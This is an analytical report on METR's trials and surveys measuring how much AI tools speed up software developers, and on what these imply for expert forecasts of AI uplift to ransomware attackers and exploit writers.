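### Sixteen people

The most common worry is the small sample. Because METR randomized tasks instead of people, 16 developers were enough to estimate AI's effect on their own work, but they are too few to show much about anyone else. They worked on unusually large and demanding projects and had agreed to give up AI on half of their tasks. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy AI users may have been less willing to do that. Nobody METR spoke to during recruitment raised this as a concern, though one participant later said it would put him off taking part again.

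About three quarters of the 16 developers were slower with AI and the rest were faster. Each completed between two and 28 tasks, too few to read much into any one person's figure. In a comment under *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, another participant said the range METR had calculated for him ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. He didn't dispute the overall result, but he objected to people generalizing too far from it.

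### Did the developers know how to use the tools?

Most of the developers (56%) had never used Cursor before the trial. The programmer Simon Willison argued that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who had only begun to learn them. Nate Rush, who ran the trial with Joel Becker, replied to Willison on behalf of the team.

Rush pointed out that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers who had no more experience with their tools than METR's did, so inexperience can't explain why METR's result was so different. More than 90% of METR's developers had already used language models, and before the result was known, the outside reviewers had considered prompting the skill that mattered. Cursor is a modified version of Visual Studio Code, an editor most of the developers had used. The experts METR asked to predict the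 result knew how little experience the developers had with Cursor and still expected a large speedup.

He also raised a problem that would affect any trial of heavy AI users. Developers who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it. Their measured speedup would then rise even if AI helped them no more, because they would be slower on the tasks they did without it. Rush accepted, however, that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of using AI, and that the trial couldn't test this.

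The trial has little data on how experience with Cursor affects speed. Developers did not seem to improve over their first 50 hours with the tool, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference to the result. One developer had more than 50 hours of experience and was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. When both are counted, the estimated speedup for developers with more than 50 hours is roughly zero.

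The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports a larger speedup, 38%, for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use, and identifies him as Quentin Anthony. Anthony has said that he didn't use Cursor in the trial, so the 38% is probably his own result and the developer with long Cursor experience is probably someone else. Either way, the 38% is weak evidence that practice with Cursor makes developers faster.

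### A participant who got faster

Anthony leads model training at the AI company Zyphra, and for the trial he worked on GPT-NeoX, an open-source program for training language models. In an interview, Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR's findings*, he said he chose a plain chat program over Cursor because he wanted to control exactly what text the model received. He also said that METR didn't interfere with how he worked and that the tasks were typical of his usual work on that code.

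He had used AI heavily since about 2021 or 2022 and had learned early which tasks it did badly. He used it for documentation, tests and tidying existing code. He found that models wrote long, messy low-level code for graphics processors, and thought this was because they had seen few good examples. He took it as a warning sign when he was struggling with the model more than with the problem. If a model hadn't produced something useful in about ten minutes, he wrote the code himself.

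These habits address some of the causes that Becker and colleagues identified, especially over-optimism and low reliability. A fixed time limit limits the time lost when the AI fails, which matters because people are reluctant to give up after half an hour of effort. He also blocked social media and did small jobs while the model worked, so that waiting didn't turn into long breaks.

Anthony expected the trial to confirm that AI speeds everyone up, and the average result shocked him. He thought the difference between him and the developers who slowed down was how well they matched the tool to the task. He had read some of the others' code and thought they were good developers, so he didn't attribute their slowdown to weak programming.

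The trial data offer some support for this. AI didn't slow developers down on the one-third of tasks where they had forecast the largest savings from it, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. So the developers could tell roughly which tasks suited AI, though they overestimated how much it would help. Using AI only on the most promising tasks might have avoided much of the slowdown, but the trial didn't test that rule, and Anthony is one self-disciplined user with a stake in AI.

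### Hourly pay and old models

METR paid developers by the hour, so nobody earned more by finishing sooner. Becker and colleagues argue that a bonus for each finished task would have encouraged developers to split tasks up or lower their standards, and they expected hourly pay to have little effect on how people worked. That seems reasonable for the comparison as a whole, because a developer who takes it easy does so with or without AI. But AI creates pauses, and hourly pay makes it more comfortable to sit idle during them. The recordings show a larger share of idle time with AI, which fits this explanation but would also fit developers having nothing to do while they waited.

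The age of the models is now a stronger reason for caution. Becker and colleagues did not claim that the result would last, and they expected that faster and more reliable AI could speed up these same developers. In their early tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the central part of a task from several of the projects without help, but they usually left out documentation and important tests or broke the project's style rules.

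METR began repeating the trial with newer tools in August 2025. It thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026, but so many refused to work without it that the new figures are unreliable.

### What the trial does not show

Every developer in METR's trial worked both with and without AI, and the trial tested the tools that these 16 people chose in early 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer misread both points, writing that METR gave AI to some developers and not to others, and that the finding applies to all AI tools. In a post about the trial, METR (2025) described how hard it is to present a surprising result so that people don't misread it, without slanting it toward METR's own views.

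Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI fails to speed up most developers, since their 16 don't represent most software work, and they make no claim about fields other than software development. Even for these same developers and projects, they leave open that later models would help, or that the models available then would if people used them better. A tool adapted to one project might help more than unmodified Cursor did, and so might a system that tries many solutions and keeps the best. Developers with far more AI experience might also see a speedup.

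Becker and colleagues also don't conclude that AI was useless to the developers they studied, as some of the 16 seem to have been faster with it. Two likely causes of the slowdown, the developers' deep familiarity with the code and the size and age of the projects, are absent from much other programming. They say their results are consistent with substantial speedups on small new projects and in code that a developer doesn't know. The trial can't show how large those speedups might be, because all 16 developers worked on projects they already knew.

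## The repeat trial of late 2025 and the loss of a comparison without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to test whether the slowdown had lasted. The raw figures show a modest speedup, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that these figures probably understate the gain.

### The raw results

The second trial kept the main rules of the first. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 were new. They worked in 143 repositories (each holding one project's code), and METR gathered data on more than 800 tasks. The new recruits' projects were more varied and included smaller and younger ones. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

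| Group | Time change | Confidence interval | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

As in the first trial, METR calls a negative time change a speedup, so its "speedup of -18%" means 18% less time with AI. Both groups' intervals run from a meaningful gain to a small loss, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

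Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, found posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, and pointed out that METR considered the data too compromised to support that claim. The posts also reported the 18% time saving as a gain in output, which would be 22%. The 18% figure covers only ten people, and the estimate for the other 47 was close to zero.

Some of the change from +19% to −18% may be the effect of a year's progress in AI, but only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and small trials can differ a lot for other reasons. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, assumed that AI's effect varies between groups of developers as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, a repeat with the same AI could find that developers took anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193%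 more. This uncertainty applies most to the new recruits, since the returning developers had all been in the first trial.

METR believes the gain is growing, but it bases this on conversations with participants and calls the trial data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Its *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary for the public, made the stronger claim that the new data suggested "material acceleration", which the intervals alone don't support.

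### Why METR expects the true gain to be larger

The trial first had trouble with recruitment, because a growing share of developers told METR that they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks they chose. The trial therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI. The cut in pay probably made this worse, though METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause.

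Those who did take part then chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three. Over all ten, the time falls from 20 hours to 15.1, a speed factor of 1.32. If the developer keeps the three tasks that suit AI best out of the trial, the trial finds a 5% saving and a speed factor of 1.05. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer removed those tasks before assignment.

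This kind of selection had already begun in the first trial. One participant, who worked on the code of the online forum LessWrong, wrote afterwards that he hadn't wanted to risk having to work without AI on tasks that felt especially important or daunting. He also submitted well-defined tasks more readily than large open-ended ones, where he suspected AI might have helped more. The 19% slowdown may therefore be a little too pessimistic as an estimate of AI's effect on his work as a whole, although he agreed that AI might have slowed him down on the tasks he submitted.

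Some developers in the second trial were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that turn out to be hard, only the easier ones remain in the average, and working without AI looks faster than it is.

Agents made the recorded times unreliable too. A developer might start an agent on one task and do something unrelated while it ran. If the agent took an hour and the developer logs all of it, the task looks slow, even though it needed perhaps ten minutes of attention. Logging only the ten minutes measures the labour fairly but doesn't show how long the task took to finish. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

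For these reasons, METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. It also says the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. The lower-bound argument depends on AI actually helping more with the missing tasks, not just on developers expecting it to. Developers in the first trial could tell roughly which tasks suited AI, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but nobody knows its size.

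The estimate of AI's speedup could also be too high. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they had AI. If their work was less thorough with AI, part of the measured speedup would come from doing less.

The other distortion is the loss of unaided skill, which a member of METR's team had raised after the first trial. *Cyborg evals* argues that almost all software engineers now depend on AI so heavily that they are slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. Its example is a task that took eight hours without AI in 2024 and would now take 20. If the same task takes seven hours with AI, the speed factor is 2.9 relative to today's unaided engineer but only 1.14 relative to the engineer of 2024. METR's estimate may therefore be a lower bound on the gain over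 today's unaided engineers and still overstate the gain over those of 2024.

### Differences between tasks and between developers

METR published its data, so others could check whether AI's effect varied enough for the missing tasks to matter. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) applied a regression like METR's to all the tasks together and found that AI saved 6% of the time. TFD then split the tasks by the forecasts that developers had made before the coin flip. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

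A further model, which let the effect of AI vary by developer, estimated an average time saving of 7%, and 25% for the developer with the highest estimate. The highest of 57 estimates is always partly due to luck, although this type of model reduces that effect by pulling each developer's estimate toward the average.

TFD also made a rough adjustment for missing tasks and developers, assuming that the trial had lost half of each. The two groups of tasks differed by 7 points, so TFD averaged the overall saving of 6% with 13%, which gives 9.5%. The same step raises the top developer's saving from 25% to 28.5%. The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%, and TFD gets 20% from unrounded figures.

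TFD leaned toward large speedups on purpose, choosing the one-hour cut-off partly because it widened the gap, and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. None of these figures has a confidence interval. TFD also assumes that half of the tasks are missing, which looks generous because METR refers to a minority. But its method treats the missing tasks as similar to the best of those submitted, which could be far too cautious. The developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks described a saving of 90%. If there were many such tasks, even 20% would be too low.

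### METR's six proposals and what came of them

In the same update, METR listed six other ways to study productivity. Three would still compare people under controlled conditions, and the other three would not require a group to give up AI.

| Proposal | Reason for it | Outcome by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly better paid | More people would follow the rules | None known |
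| A fixed task for everyone | Developers can't hold back tasks | A pilot comparing two AI models |
| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Less selection of tasks, but more refusals and less precision | The same pilot |
| Observational data | People work as they normally do | An estimate from the amount of code merged at Anthropic |
| Questionnaires | Cheap and quick | A survey of 349 technical workers |
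| Tests of agents working alone | Shows what agents can finish by themselves | New test results in November |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model). METR randomly assigned them to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed factor of 1.8. METR counted only hours of active human work, which avoids the problem of how to log time while an agent runs.

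But everyone in the pilot used AI, so the 1.8 is the gain from replacing one strong model with a stronger one. Multiplying it by the 1.22 from the second trial would not give a valid total, because the people, the work and the older tools were all different.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, took the observational route and wrote that developers' preference for AI had ruled out a randomized trial. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa asked how much more research that implied. If M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, a standard economic model gives

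uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

when coding took half their time and nothing else got faster. More lines don't always mean more work, however. By a rough estimate from METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4, and a more detailed version of the model then puts the uplift between about 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

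METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 used the company's own past as another substitute for a group without AI. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), METR drew on benchmark scores, code counts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. That figure measures the whole company's progress, which depends on much besides how fast its staff work.

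Tests of agents alone have problems of their own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Earlier that year, METR had reported that the best models were nearly too capable for even its enlarged set of test tasks to measure.

Meanwhile, comparisons without AI have been getting harder to run. In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and it regards the answer as weak evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher surveyed at the company would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff to keep their coding agents for three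 months. These trades are hypothetical, but people who answer this way won't readily join a trial that could randomly assign them to work without AI.

### The same problems in a trial of exploit writers

A trial that copied METR's design with professional exploit writers would probably suffer from the same distortions and a few more.

| Distortion | Effect on the measured speedup |
|---|---|
| Specialists who rely on AI refuse to take part | Too small |
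| Specialists hold back tasks they don't want to do unaided | Too small |
| Specialists give up on hard tasks when they can't use AI | Too small |
| Specialists log the hours in which an agent works alone | Too small |
| Specialists have lost some of their unaided skill | Too large, compared with the time before AI |
| Exploits written with AI are less reliable | Too large |
| Specialists hold back secret targets | Unclear |

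Refusals would do more damage in a trial of expert hackers than in one of developers, because there are fewer specialists to replace those who decline. Unfinished tasks also need different treatment, with the hours spent on them counted, because failure is a normal outcome of the work. Suppose every attempt takes ten hours, and specialists succeed in four attempts out of ten without AI and eight out of ten with it. A trial that timed only the successes would show no speedup. When all the hours are counted, each working exploit takes 25 hours without AI and 12.5 with it, a speed factor of 2.

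METR's most suitable proposal for a small pool of specialists is to use fixed tasks, combined with a short, well-paid trial. The researchers choose the tasks, so participants can't withhold any. The researchers can also require an exploit to work a set number of times before it counts as finished. A specialist who wouldn't give up AI for months might do so for a few days.

METR's pilot assigned each person to one condition, but a trial with few specialists should have each of them do some tasks with AI and some without. Suppose 12 specialists do six tasks each, and AI makes all of them 1.5 times as fast. Suppose also that one person's times typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 from task to task, and that the specialists differ from one another by a factor of about 1.8. If half the specialists have AI for every task and half never do, the 95% interval for the speedup runs from roughly 0.7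 to 3.1, which includes a slowdown. If each specialist instead has AI for three randomly chosen tasks, the interval runs from roughly 1.2 to 1.9. The second design also doesn't require anyone to do every task without AI.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving ordinary software engineers a fixed set of 50 tasks that average an hour each with AI, and estimates that this would cost about $10,000 for each new model. Testing experts in a field such as cybersecurity might cost ten times as much. The proposal also saves money by estimating how long the tasks would take without AI, whereas a trial with specialists would have to pay for that slower work too.

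Fixed tasks, like all set exercises, also tend to favor AI. The researchers would need targets that neither the specialists nor the models had seen before, and that they already know contain a usable flaw. Such a trial could measure how fast specialists find and exploit a flaw, but it would miss the time they lose on targets that have none.

If too many specialists refused to work without AI even for a few days, researchers could still compare an older model with a newer one, as METR did in its pilot. They would learn how much the newer model adds for an expert who already uses AI, but not the total gain over working without AI.

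## Self-reported and forecast speedups compared with measured ones

Asking people how much faster AI makes them is cheaper than running a trial, and nobody has to work without AI. Experts can also forecast the speedup of people they have never watched at work, which is how Murray and colleagues estimated the speedup for AI-assisted attackers. Both methods depend on people judging AI's effect correctly, but in METR's 2025 trial, people thought AI had sped developers up when it had slowed them down.

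### Forecast, memory and clock

Besides the 16 developers' own forecasts and later estimates, Becker and colleagues collected predictions of the trial's result from two groups of outside experts.

| Source of the figure | Time change | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Forecast by the 16 developers before their tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
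| Estimate by the same developers after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The outside experts' forecasts were the least accurate, although the experts had read a detailed description of the trial. Each could earn up to $50 (about a third of them up to $100), and the payment shrank with the square of the error. Economists and machine-learning specialists were wrong by almost the same amount, even though they know quite different things about AI.

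Becker and colleagues' developers misjudged how AI would affect their task times, but they could usually tell a long task from a short one. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks done with AI, about as high as for tasks done without it. A high correlation doesn't rule out an error that affects every forecast equally. If a developer forecasts 40, 60 and 80 minutes for three tasks with AI, and they take 60, 90 and 120, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every forecast is a third too short.

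Using the tools for many hours barely changed the developers' estimates of how much AI sped them up. A likely reason is that they did each task only once. Someone who finishes a task with AI in two hours never finds out that it would have taken 100 minutes without it. Where AI made the work less tiring, developers could also have mistaken less effort for less time, though the trial didn't test this.

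*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites earlier research on Copilot in which participants underestimated, rather than overestimated, how much the tool had helped them.

Across the wider literature, self-reports tend to be more favorable than measured results. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of coding assistants, found more neutral and negative results among objective measures and statistically tested effects than among perceived ones. Question wording may explain part of the difference. If a survey asks whether people agree that AI makes them more productive, people it slowed down and people it didn't affect can both only disagree, so their answers don't distinguish a slowdown from no effect. The gains in *Vibe Coding* span about 70 percentage points, with self-reported and vendor-reported gains at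 the top and independently measured ones at the bottom. Those studies covered different people, tasks and tools, so misjudgment can't explain the whole gap.

### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people about their gains from AI. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Half of them regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

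METR asked people about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked how much more their work was worth with AI to them, their team or their managers. One value question was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

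The median answer for speed was 3 times as fast, and the median for value was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the wording. METR designed two of the value questions to get roughly the same answer, but the answers did not come out close, which suggests that people find such questions hard to answer. METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses because they contained contradictory or impossible answers. The remaining answers were broadly consistent, but they could still be wrong.

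When asked in the same words about each date, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 1.3 is close to the speed factor of 1.32 that developers in METR's first trial forecast at about the time of the first date, when their recorded times gave 0.84, a slowdown. The survey's respondents were different people doing different work, so 1.3 may be right for them. But it doesn't confirm the developers' forecasts, because both figures are people's own estimates.

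METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, so they may have corrected for it, or overcorrected. Their work may also suit AI less well, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit it better. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, that its staff corrected for the gap.

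METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed a gain of 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gain. Two others gave descriptions that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth did seem to have agents getting through an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

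No tenfold claim held up as a claim about value, but METR checked only the most extreme answers and relied on its researchers' own judgment. For future surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than the workers themselves.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

METR tried to estimate speedups from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which record what the user asked for and what the agent did. Seven members of METR's technical staff produced the transcripts in January 2026.

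METR compared two times for each person and day. For the time with AI, it counted the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, so an hour in which an agent worked alone added nothing. It counted each period once even if the person was supervising several agents. For the time without AI, a language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work by hand. METR told the model to leave out failed attempts and time spent setting up the agents.

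Dividing the second time by the first gave speed factors from about 1.5 to 13. Six of the seven people had central estimates between 2.1 and 6.3. The seventh had a central estimate of 11.6, often had more than ten sessions open, and ran more than two main agents at once on average.

METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on the true gain. The transcripts omit work that people chose to do without AI, and including it would lower the overall speedup. For example, someone who codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours of work in eight, a speedup of 2.5 times. The judge's estimates also assumed a generic experienced engineer, whereas staff mostly work on things they specialise in and would have been quicker.

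The judge's estimates are themselves shaky. METR compared them with 34 human estimates and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three, and mostly longer. The human estimates were guesses about how long work would have taken without AI, not measured times. In METR's 2025 trial, guesses of that kind were informative about which tasks were long, but that doesn't show that guesses made after an agent has done the work are reliable. The method might replace self-reports, but when METR asked several staff members to estimate their own speedup, every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts.

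Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied a version of this method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken without AI. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days on which an engineer produced more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of unassisted work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. No engineer could do that much alone in a day, so AI must have contributed if the estimates are roughly right. But the highest of the three models' estimates was typically 2.5 times the lowest, and METR's check against human estimates doesn't apply here, because Epoch AI gave its models code changes instead of transcripts. Epoch AI also treats its results as an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

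### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR's survey and its transcript study both ran into task substitution, the shift toward work that AI has made quicker. Because of it, the question "how much faster are you?" has more than one correct answer. METR distinguishes three:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster someone can do the mix of work they would have chosen before AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the mix of work they choose now would take without AI.
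- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output is, when they are free to choose their mix in both cases.

If a person does x tasks of each type and each takes time t, with a superscript 0 for before AI and 1 for after, the two time-based measures are

uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

The only difference is the mix of tasks. In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request. Before AI, the engineer splits the day equally and produces four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day equally, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

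The old mix would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new mix takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 50%. METR supposes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so that neither is worth much without the other. The value then rises 41%, from 4 to about 5.7. In METR's second example, pull requests took five hours before AI and take one hour with it.

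| Effect of AI on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Five times as fast | +67% | +124% | +200% |

The gain in value from AI falls between the uplift on the old mix of tasks and the uplift on the new mix. An engineer with AI could keep the old mix and use the saved time to do more of it. If the engineer chooses a different mix, it must be worth at least as much, so the gain in value is at least the uplift on the old tasks. An engineer without AI would not have chosen the new mix, because some other mix would have been just as valuable and taken less time. Measuring uplift against the time the new mix would take by hand therefore overstates what AI contributed.

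In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that uplift is at least as large on new tasks as on old ones, for people who divide their time optimally and for whom doubling every kind of output doubles its value. People also have to know how much AI helps with each task. If they're wrong about that, as the developers in METR's first trial were, they may move time toward tasks where AI only seems to help, and end up with less uplift on new tasks than on old ones.

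Uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One *Formal Uplift* author began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Each would previously have taken him months, so his uplift on that work was enormous. But he had done almost no such programming before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him.

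A security specialist could have the same experience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a penetration tester used to spend 40 hours a week on a client's systems and that AI doesn't speed up this work. The tester now spends 35 hours on the client and five having an agent write exploits for ten old, publicly documented flaws in products the client doesn't use. Writing those exploits by hand would have taken 80 hours, so uplift on new tasks is (35 + 80) / 40, or about 2.9. If the exploits are worth as much to the tester as six hours of client work, uplift in value is 41/40, or about 1.03. Uplift on old tasks is 1.

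The tester could honestly report being almost three times as fast. A criminal who attacks anyone with out-of-date software might get real value from the same ten exploits, so whether a task is a Cadillac task depends on the person's goal.

People can make a similar mistake when they apply a speedup on some tasks to a whole category of work. METR raises this objection to Tamkin and McCrory's 2025 estimate that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people saved about 80% of the time on the tasks they brought to Claude. But someone who gets a paragraph translated in a fifth of the time hasn't necessarily become five times as fast at translation in general. Similarly, a specialist may give an agent the exploits that suit it and keep the awkward ones, so a speedup on the first group would be weak evidence of a speedup on the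 second.

Respondents to METR's survey reported 3 times the speed but 1.4 to 2 times the value, and task substitution probably explains part of that difference. METR expected a difference and was surprised that it wasn't larger. In the 2025 trial, the developers misjudged AI's effect. Task substitution can't explain the gap between their beliefs and the recorded times, because both concerned the same tasks, which the developers had listed in advance.

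### Expert forecasts of hacking uplift

Murray and colleagues had no trial of attackers to draw on, so they asked experts. A companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explains that they used expert judgment because there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI, and that safety engineers in fields such as nuclear power have long done the same where data are scarce. The shortage of data also makes the resulting models hard to test.

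Murray and colleagues gave human experts one of their nine scenarios, in which criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with $10 million to $50 million in annual revenue, encrypting their files with ransomware and demanding payment. For the other eight, they prompted a language model to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the output for implausible values.

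They approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. The procedure went as follows:

1. Each expert considered a problem from a standard test of AI hacking ability and assumed that attackers had an AI able to solve it and every easier one.
2. For each part of the attack, the expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them, with reasons.
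3. The experts discussed their answers in an online meeting led by people with strong forecasting records.
4. They then gave a second, final set of estimates on their own.
5. Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers and drew many random combinations from these to get a range for the total damage.

Ten quantities at five levels of AI ability came to 50 estimates per expert in each round, although Murray and colleagues skipped steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

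Murray and colleagues assumed that, without AI, ten such groups would each attempt 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to about $102 million of damage a year. The human experts expected AI to raise the damage far more than the simulated experts did, by over ten times as much in some comparisons. A few extreme outcomes pulled the human experts' average above the range covering the middle half of outcomes.

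The number of attacks each group attempts per year is the closest quantity to a speed factor. The simulated experts' most likely figure was about 215 with the best AI of late 2025, and about 250 with an AI that could solve every problem in the chosen tests. Both are close to the baseline of 200, but the range for the first runs from 71 to 588. The comparison is also imperfect because the baseline is an average, while the AI figures are most likely values. For quantities like this one, the simulated experts' answers were up to 70% lower than the human experts'.

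The human experts who expected many more attacks argued that technical work, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, takes up most of a group's time and that AI could cut it drastically. Others doubted that groups would want to launch so many more attacks, since that might attract attention. The forecast therefore depends partly on an assumption about how much AI speeds up exploit writing, and the experts had no measurement to base it on. Using the forecast as evidence for that speedup would be circular.

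### Does the developers' error count against these forecasts?

In 2025, economists and machine-learning experts badly misjudged how much AI would speed up skilled technical people. The cybersecurity experts who expected drastic time savings were making the same sort of judgment with even less evidence, so there is a good case that their forecasts are unreliable too.

The careful procedure may not have helped much with this, because discussion and averaging reduce errors that differ from one expert to the next but not an error that all nine share. The near-identical forecasts of 39% and 38% in METR's trial show how widely people can share such an error. There were also signs of carelessness or confusion. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the baseline, which the expert had apparently overlooked, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI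 ability.

However, most of the quantities in the ransomware scenario measure something other than time, such as the chance of success or the cost of recovery. A mistake about developers' speed doesn't obviously carry over to estimates of how often a small company's backups fail. The cybersecurity experts also gave ranges, whereas METR had asked its forecasters for a single figure. And they considered limits unrelated to technical speed. Some pointed out that new criminals struggle to join established ransomware operations, one of which demanded a deposit of one bitcoin.

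The 2025 forecasters may also have been wrong mainly because the developers were an unusual group. Their forecast of 39% less time was too optimistic for veterans working on their own large projects, but it lies between the 21% that Google measured on an unfamiliar change and the 56% from the web server exercise. If the forecasters had those results in mind, their mistake was applying a reasonable general estimate to the wrong people. The cybersecurity experts could be making the same mistake, or their scenario could be closer to the typical case, since a criminal group attacks many unfamiliar targets.

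The developers' error is a good reason to widen the range around the experts' estimates of the number of attacks. It is a weaker reason to lower those estimates, and it has little bearing on the estimates of success and damage. Researchers may eventually be able to check a model against real losses. As the companion paper points out, if the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses don't change, they will know to revise it.

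### Why no fixed discount works

It would be convenient to take the error from METR's trial and remove it from every other self-report. If a hacker claims to be three times as fast with AI, the corrected figure depends on how one describes the error:

| Correction taken from METR's 2025 trial | A claimed factor of 3 becomes |
|---|---|
| Divide by the developers' error after the trial (1.25 / 0.84) | 2.0 |
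| Divide by the economists' error (1.64 / 0.84) | 1.5 |
| Add 39 percentage points to the time change | 1.4 |

The trial doesn't show which of these is right. Even the first is uncertain, because the measured slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The corrected factor of 2.0 would be 2.4 with a 2% slowdown and 1.7 with a 39% slowdown. The participants in the Copilot research who underestimated their gain would have needed an upward correction.

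There is also almost no data to check a discount against. When METR reported its survey, it knew of only one study that had compared survey answers with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure, its own trial of 16 developers using early-2025 tools. METR adds that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or before, while most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later, after agents had improved greatly. Some of the gap between surveys and experiments may therefore be a real difference between older and newer tools, which a discount would wrongly remove.

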